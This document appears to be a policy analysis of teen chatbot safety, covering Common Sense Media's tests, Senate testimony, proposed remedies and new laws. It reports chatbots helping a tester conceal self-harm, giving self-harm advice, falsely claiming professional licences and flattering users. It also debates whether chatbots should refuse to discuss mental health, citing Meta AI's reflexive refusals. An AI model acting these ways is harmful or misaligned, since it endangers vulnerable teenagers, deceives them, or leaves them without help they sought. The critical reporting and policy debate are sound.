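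Common Sense Media's demonstration compared two ChatGPT conversations. In the first, a tester made a single explicit statement about self-harm, and ChatGPT gave crisis lines and urged the tester to tell an adult. In the second, which was longer, another tester was less explicit, and ChatGPT helped conceal the marks. Either the length or the less explicit wording could explain the different responses. A better-controlled test would give the chatbot the same sentence in the first message and again in the fiftieth.

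Chatbots can also fail early in a conversation. Education Week (2025) reported that in a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ChatGPT gave a tester posing as a teenager advice on self-harm within two minutes.

### Chatbots posing as therapists

Megan Garcia testified that the chatbot her son used had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. Prinstein told the hearing that a Character.AI bot had called itself a licensed psychologist, and that the APA had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots using terms that imply medical qualifications. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that "psychologist" is a regulated title, but that most states don't regulate "therapist" or "psychotherapy".

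When a chatbot falsely claims to be licensed, a teenager has a reason to trust bad advice and to stop looking for a real professional. The FTC can already act against deceptive business practices, so the APA's complaint did not depend on a new law. But a ban on false titles would do little about ChatGPT or Gemini, which can sound like a counsellor without claiming to be one. In the November tests, the four general-purpose chatbots rarely explained that they could not assess a teenager's condition.

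### Should chatbots refuse to discuss mental health?

Torney concluded that no teenager should use any chatbot for mental health support until the technology improves dramatically, and he wanted companies to block that use for minors. He said companies defend allowing it by claiming that a refusal could itself do harm, and he called this argument "false and cynical".

A teenager who finally tells a chatbot about cutting herself, and is told it can't discuss the subject, may decide not to tell anyone else. Common Sense Media similarly criticised Meta AI for often answering requests for healthy support with "Sorry, I can't help", which it said taught teenagers that asking for help leads to rejection. It added that child development experts recommend rewarding such requests. The November assessment also praised replies that a blanket refusal would rule out. Claude connected scattered signs of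 a possible mental health episode and kept urging the tester to see a school counsellor, and medical experts rated some of ChatGPT's personalised advice as quite helpful.

Some evidence also supports Torney's position. A chatbot that misses a teenager's psychosis or gives diet tips to one with an eating disorder may be worse than no chatbot, especially if the teenager believes she has had help. Referring her to a helpline may not be enough if the conversation continues. At the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota noted that ChatGPT had referred Adam Raine to a suicide hotline several times and then kept encouraging him.

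Neither side can show what happens to teenagers after a refusal. Common Sense Media argues that chatbots delay real treatment, but its November tests did not measure teenagers' health or whether they followed advice to seek help. The group has also been quick to discount evidence of benefit. The Markup (2025) reported that, in an earlier assessment, the group called a study of users of the companion app Replika limited because they had used it for only a month. That criticism is fair, but these assessments include no longer-term study showing that refusal works better.

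People disagree less about how a chatbot should handle a crisis than Torney's language suggests. Common Sense Media wants it to give crisis contacts, urge the teenager to reach a trusted adult at once, and then end the conversation or redirect it firmly, without asking a follow-up question. Few people would object to such a brief handover. A teenager who is anxious about school and wants to talk most evenings is a harder case. Torney would turn her away too, but the tests of severe illness provide little evidence about whether that would leave her better off.

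### What the tests leave out

Testers choose their prompts to find failures. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee read out a Meta spokesman's response to *The Wall Street Journal*'s tests of sexual conversations with minors. He had called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The lawsuits make "hypothetical" hard to defend, but the complaint about manufactured scenarios is partly fair when someone uses a failure rate to estimate harm. Even if Meta AI failed in exactly four out of five crisis conversations, nobody could work out how many teenagers it had endangered without knowing how many have such conversations and what they do next. Companies hold some of that information. Torney asked them to publish how often their filters miss dangerous material and how often they block harmless material, broken down by age.

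The testers also work at some legal risk. Torney acknowledged that the assessments technically violate the terms of service of virtually every major platform they cover. OpenAI prohibited "unsolicited safety testing", Meta prohibited overriding safety filters, and Character.AI prohibited users from misrepresenting who they were. Companies may choose not to enforce these rules against a children's charity, but they could close its accounts halfway through a test. The Decoder reported that Meta's own contractors used similar methods, sending rival chatbots thousands of crisis prompts written from a minor's perspective.

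Torney sorted companies by how far they had cooperated with his organisation:

| Cooperation | Companies and products |
|---|---|
| High | Khanmigo, Snap, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Moderate | Curipod, MagicSchool |
| Low | Meta, Character.AI, TikTok, Perplexity, Replika, Nomi, Stability AI |

This is one organisation's experience, and a company that cooperates may still make an unsafe product. Google and OpenAI were in the top group, but Torney's examples of affirmed delusions came from their chatbots.

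Common Sense Media has since moved the work to its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that testers often repeat a prompt, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, and that a product must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The overall rating still depends on the researchers' judgement of how likely and how severe each harm is. The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no control over the results.

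### Safeguards and results since the hearing

In October 2025, the month after the hearing, Meta said parents would be able to turn off its AI characters or block particular characters, and see what their children discussed with them without reading the full chats, according to Fortune (2025). It later stopped teenagers from using the characters. When the four-chatbot assessment came out in November 2025, a Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the tests predated "important updates".

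By July 2026, Meta AI was also alerting parents if a teenager's chat suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). The alerts go only to parents who supervise their child's account. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reports that the number of American teenagers under such supervision had more than doubled in a year.

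OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger built-in protections, less friend-like behaviour and notifications to parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and in October its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. In 2025, Common Sense Media had called ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, PBS reported. The institute found that some protections had weakened in the new teen mode, but ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, so the change in rating does not necessarily mean that the whole product had got worse.

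Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parental alert arrived. Klein (2026), in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*, describes the problem as a failure to report unsafe conversations "in a timely manner", so alerts may sometimes arrive late. A parent who has switched them on could easily take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

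## What the experts asked Congress to do, and what followed

Torney and Prinstein both wanted Congress to act immediately, and both thought developers, rather than parents, should carry most of the responsibility. They differed most over AI companions. Torney wanted to keep under-18s away from them, while Prinstein asked for conditions on how chatbots are built and sold rather than a general ban.

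| Harm | What Torney asked for | What Prinstein asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Age assurance and limits on companions for under-18s | Limits on design that maximises engagement, AI literacy lessons, long-term research |
| Deception | Regular reminders that AI has no feelings | Persistent disclosure, and a ban on posing as a licensed professional |
| Dangerous replies | Mandatory testing, with public reports of failures | Independent testing before release, and human review in high-risk cases |
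| Injury without redress | Liability for companies and an end to forced arbitration | A decision on who is liable |
| Exploitation of private disclosures | Privacy law that covers what children type | No sale of minors' data, and the most protective settings by default |
| Slow federal action | Freedom for states to legislate | No request |

An appendix to Prinstein's written statement pairs each harm with a remedy, and some of the remedies are surprisingly mild. He proposes literacy lessons in school for the loss of social skills, which he described at the hearing as part of "a crisis for our species", and more research for relationships without friction. Lessons might help a teenager recognise flattery, but Prinstein had also argued that teenagers struggle to stop even when they know better. In his written answers, he went further and said the law must require developers to change sycophantic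 design.

### A ban, or a test that companions must pass

When Senator Britt asked each witness for the one thing that would make a difference, Torney replied: "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." His written answers of October 2025 contain a narrower rule. Torney proposed that no company should offer a child a companion chatbot that is capable of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
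- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law
- engaging in sexual interactions
- encouraging secrecy or isolation
- putting validation of the child above the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of these safeguards

Under this rule, a company could offer a 15-year-old a companion if it had made the companion safe enough. The difference between this and a ban depends on how strictly "capable" is interpreted. Testing cannot prove that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, because its replies vary, so a strict reading would exclude every companion now on sale. A regulator could instead ask whether the harm was foreseeable after thorough testing, but Torney did not suggest a threshold.

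Torney's wording closely follows AB 1064, a California bill that Common Sense Media sponsored. According to Newsday, the bill covered systems that simulate a "humanlike relationship" by retaining personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions, and the state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation. Technology companies objected that it would take away useful tools such as AI tutors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, eight days before Torney returned his answers, saying that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these systems altogether.

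The objection about tutors is partly right. A program that remembers a pupil's mistakes in algebra would not fit that description, but one that also asked an anxious pupil how she was feeling might. Lawmakers could exempt tutoring products. General-purpose chatbots are harder to regulate, because a teenager can use one account for both homework and comfort. Torney wanted companies to allow homework help but block use for comfort, which requires the chatbot to detect when a conversation has become personal. In Common Sense Media's own tests, chatbots were poor at recognizing hints.

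### Checking users' ages

A company can't apply special rules to minors without some idea of which users are minors. Torney wrote that determined children could get past existing age checks within minutes. He wanted a system that went beyond asking users their age, was proportionate to the product's risks, and collected and shared as little data as possible.

These aims conflict. Asking users for their date of birth reveals little about them, but they can easily lie. An identity document is more reliable, but it can attach a real name to an account that holds someone's private thoughts. Software that estimates age from a face or from behaviour avoids the document but makes mistakes. If a service with 100 million adult users wrongly classed 3% of them as minors, three million adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's version. Any minors it classed as adults would lose their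 protection without anyone noticing. Torney asked companies to publish their accuracy rates, which would at least let lawmakers see how often each error occurs.

The technology think tank ITIF opposes mandatory age verification. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that such rules are overly restrictive and inconvenience adults, and recommends a "child flag" instead. A parent marks a device or account as a child's and services respond to the mark, so adults don't have to prove their age. This protects privacy much better than age verification, but it doesn't protect children whose parents never set the flag, and many parents don't know that their teenager uses chatbots.

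Prinstein's written recommendations do not include age assurance. The safe-by-default settings he recommends could apply to everyone at first, but adults who wanted to change them would still have to show that they were adults.

### Why Prinstein said "It's not the content"

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. Megan Garcia testified that Character.AI had claimed this protection for its chatbots' messages to her son, and that the court in her case had so far rejected the argument. She expected companies to keep making it.

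Prinstein offered senators a way around the free-speech problem. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that the trouble with social media was functions such as likes and notifications, and that the trouble with AI was programming that keeps children engaged and tricks them into believing that chatbots are human. "It's not the content," he said. A company has a weaker free-speech defence if a court accepts that the law regulates how its product works.

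The distinction works well for some measures. A limit on session length applies whatever a teenager is discussing, and rules on notifications and default settings are similar. But most of the chatbot behavior that worried Prinstein consists of words. Enforcing a law against constant agreement requires judging whether a reply agrees too much, which depends on what the reply says. Most of the items on Torney's list also concern content, so his rule would probably be harder to defend in court than Prinstein's proposals. However, some of that content, such as sexual material that is obscene for minors, already has little or no legal protection.

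Disclosure rules compel companies to speak, but courts often accept short factual notices on commercial products. Age checks have some support from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court in 2025 upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. However, an ordinary conversation about loneliness is very different from pornography. *Protecting Kids in the AI Era*, Common Sense Media's legal survey, lists age assurance and the First Amendment among the questions higher courts have not resolved.

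### Testing before release, and protection for testers

Both experts wanted someone other than the developer to test chatbots before children could use them. Torney compared this to crash tests for cars and official review of medicines. He also wanted companies to report failures publicly and to give outside researchers access to models before release.

Such tests can detect some harms better than others. An independent laboratory could send a new chatbot thousands of messages about suicide and count the bad replies. Prinstein also wanted tests for harm to users' "psychological and social development", but he said that measuring this requires following children for years. A pre-release test could check for features that might cause dependence, such as flattery or pleas not to leave, but it could not show that a product was safe for a teenager who used it throughout secondary school.

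Torney also asked for legal protection for testers, because posing as a teenager breaks most platforms' terms of service. His proposed federal safe harbour would shield good-faith safety researchers from claims over broken terms and from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It would also bar companies from retaliating by closing accounts or threatening to sue. Protection would depend on a tester's intent, methods and willingness to disclose problems responsibly, so that criminals could not use the same defence. Common Sense Media would benefit from the safe harbour, and perhaps from the public funding Torney requested for independent testing. Even so, the case for the safe harbour is strong, because much of what senators knew about these products' failures came from people who had broken the platforms' terms to find them.

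Prinstein asked for access to anonymised records of real conversations, which could show how often teenagers encounter the chatbot failures that testers provoke. Removing names may not make these records anonymous, because a long conversation about a school, a family and a diagnosis can reveal who wrote it.

### Liability and forced arbitration

A company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Durbin told the hearing that he was preparing the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut explained that companies argue that chatbots are services and that product liability law therefore does not apply to them. A law like Durbin's could remove that obstacle.

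Families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is hard when a teenager was already unwell. Liability may also make companies too cautious. The cheapest way for a company to reduce its risk might be to have its chatbot refuse every conversation about distress, as Torney wanted, whether or not refusal helps teenagers.

Many families never reach a court. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a lawsuit, by arguing that her son had accepted its terms at 15. Those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey asked both experts in writing whether Congress should ban forced arbitration in cases involving AI and minors.

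Torney said yes when asked whether mandatory arbitration should be banned. Arbitration is confidential, so other parents don't learn of the harm, and its outcomes set no precedent for later cases. He also objected to companies treating chat logs as proprietary, which can keep evidence from families. Garcia had told senators that Character.AI called her son's last messages trade secrets. Torney's ban would cover any AI product "reasonably accessible by minors". That would include nearly every popular chatbot, so the ban might also free adults from arbitration. Prinstein declined to answer because he said legal mechanisms were outside his expertise, but he had told Britt that Congress should determine who is liable when AI causes harm.

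### What parents should be able to see

Torney wanted parents to have a dashboard showing how often their child uses a chatbot and what the conversations are about. They would also receive alerts about self-harm, violence, extreme isolation or "harmful ideologies". He said this should not violate the child's privacy, but a list of topics can reveal a lot. A teenager who asks a chatbot about her sexuality, or about leaving her parents' religion, might be in danger only if her parents found out. "Harmful ideologies" is an especially risky category, because parents and companies will disagree about what belongs in it.

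Prinstein suggested giving parents less detail. They might learn that their teenager's use had been much higher than usual that week, and a teenager in acute crisis would get direct links to services staffed by people. This would better protect what teenagers confide, but it might not have been enough for Adam Raine's parents, who thought he was using ChatGPT to study.

A reasonable compromise would tell parents about immediate danger to life and otherwise report only how much the teenager uses the chatbot. The teenager should know in advance what will trigger an alert, as Torney also recommended. Emergency alerts need to be able to go to someone other than a parent, since some teenagers are in distress because of a parent.

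Either approach requires the company to analyse intimate conversations. Prinstein objected to companies building psychological profiles of minors but also wanted them to detect obsessive reassurance-seeking and persistent distress. These positions are compatible only if the law lets companies use such analysis for safety and forbids them to keep it for any other purpose, including advertising.

### What happened in Congress and at the FTC

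Before the experts testified, Hawley had asked Meta for documents about its chatbot rules, and at the hearing Blackburn threatened to subpoena the company. In October 2025 Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which comes closest to combining what the experts asked for. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a press release from his office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, as Torney had asked at the hearing. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and not professionals, two disclosures Prinstein had requested. The bill includes criminal penalties, which neither expert had requested, for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or commit violence.

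The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the vote was 22 to 0 and that the bill would require all chatbots to verify users' ages. Adults who only want help with a spreadsheet would therefore lose some privacy too. Civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

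Other senators proposed regulating companions without banning them. In June, John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff, who had sent both experts written questions, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Jon Husted of Ohio proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Their bill is closer to Torney's list of forbidden behaviour than to his call for no companions.

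The House passed its own children's online safety package at the end of June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with Senate versions left its future unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

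The FTC's inquiry required seven companies to explain how they limit harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Torney warned senators that such a study would not necessarily lead to enforcement, and he wanted the FTC to publish the results. The commission can already enforce the federal children's privacy law, but that law protects only children under 13, so it does not cover what a 14-year-old tells a chatbot. Both experts wanted new privacy legislation for this reason.

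### What the states did

California acted first. On 13 October 2025, the day he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom signed several bills that match parts of what the experts had asked for. The best known, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break, according to ArcaMax. Companies must also take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content. The three-hour reminder is a weak version of the persistent disclosure Prinstein proposed. Garcia had cited reports that Character.AI users average about two hours a day, so a typical user might never see it.

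Governor of California (2025) lists two other relevant laws. AB 489 restricts AI products from using terms that falsely imply a health-care licence, which is close to what Prinstein wanted. AB 316 stops companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted on its own, which supports Torney's aim of holding them liable. A fourth law, AB 1043, creates the age-signalling system that Common Sense Media supported in *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025). Apps will receive a user's age group from the device or app store, based on the age entered at account setup. This protects privacy but requires no proof of age, so it only partly meets Torney's demand for something better than self-declaration.

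On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed 13 more laws on children and technology, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that they include limits on chatbot sessions, which Torney had asked for in his written answers. Session limits could help with both dependence and guardrails that weaken, and they fit Prinstein's argument about free speech because they regulate a function.

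ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. Technology companies were lobbying to shape them, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that they were trying to exempt some of their key products from safety rules. Which products a law covers therefore matters as much as what it prohibits. For example, a law that covers only apps sold as companions would leave out ChatGPT.

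Torney's request that Congress leave states free to act responded to attempts to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When Klobuchar asked the witnesses whether any of them favoured blocking state laws, none did. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for federal legislation to override those laws, with an exception for state laws on child safety. That exception would favour the kind of law Torney wanted to protect, though companies can still challenge such laws in court on free-speech grounds.

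These laws overlap with the testimony, but that does not show that the testimony led to them. California's legislature had passed SB 243 and AB 1064 before the hearing, and the parents' lawsuits were putting pressure on the same politicians.

### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

In January 2024, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a partnership on AI guidelines and educational materials for families. Torney did not mention it in his opening remarks or written statement, although he criticised ChatGPT in the written statement and in his answers. Senators should have heard about it, even if it did not soften what he said.

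The two organisations disagreed about what California should do in 2025. CalMatters (2025) reported that Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 after amendments that it thought conceded too much to industry, and backed AB 1064 instead. Its chief executive, James Steyer, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules* reports that OpenAI described the new California legislation as a "meaningful move forward".

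They then prepared rival ballot measures on children and AI, which they merged into a joint proposal in January 2026. In March, Common Sense Media endorsed a new bill in the California legislature. In *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), Steyer praised limits on manipulation, protection of children's data and accountability for companies. He called the bill "a baseline of responsibility" and did not mention keeping under-18s off AI companions.

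The group had already supported conditional rules in AB 1064, which it sponsored before the merger, and in Torney's written answers, so this is less of a retreat from Torney's "no AI companions for minors" than it appears. The clearer change is that the group became willing to support a baseline in 2026, after rejecting SB 243 as too weak in 2025. Working with OpenAI may have encouraged that change, and so may Newsom's veto, which had shown that a stricter bill could fail. Despite the alliance with OpenAI, the Youth AI Safety Institute did not give ChatGPT a good rating in October 2026.
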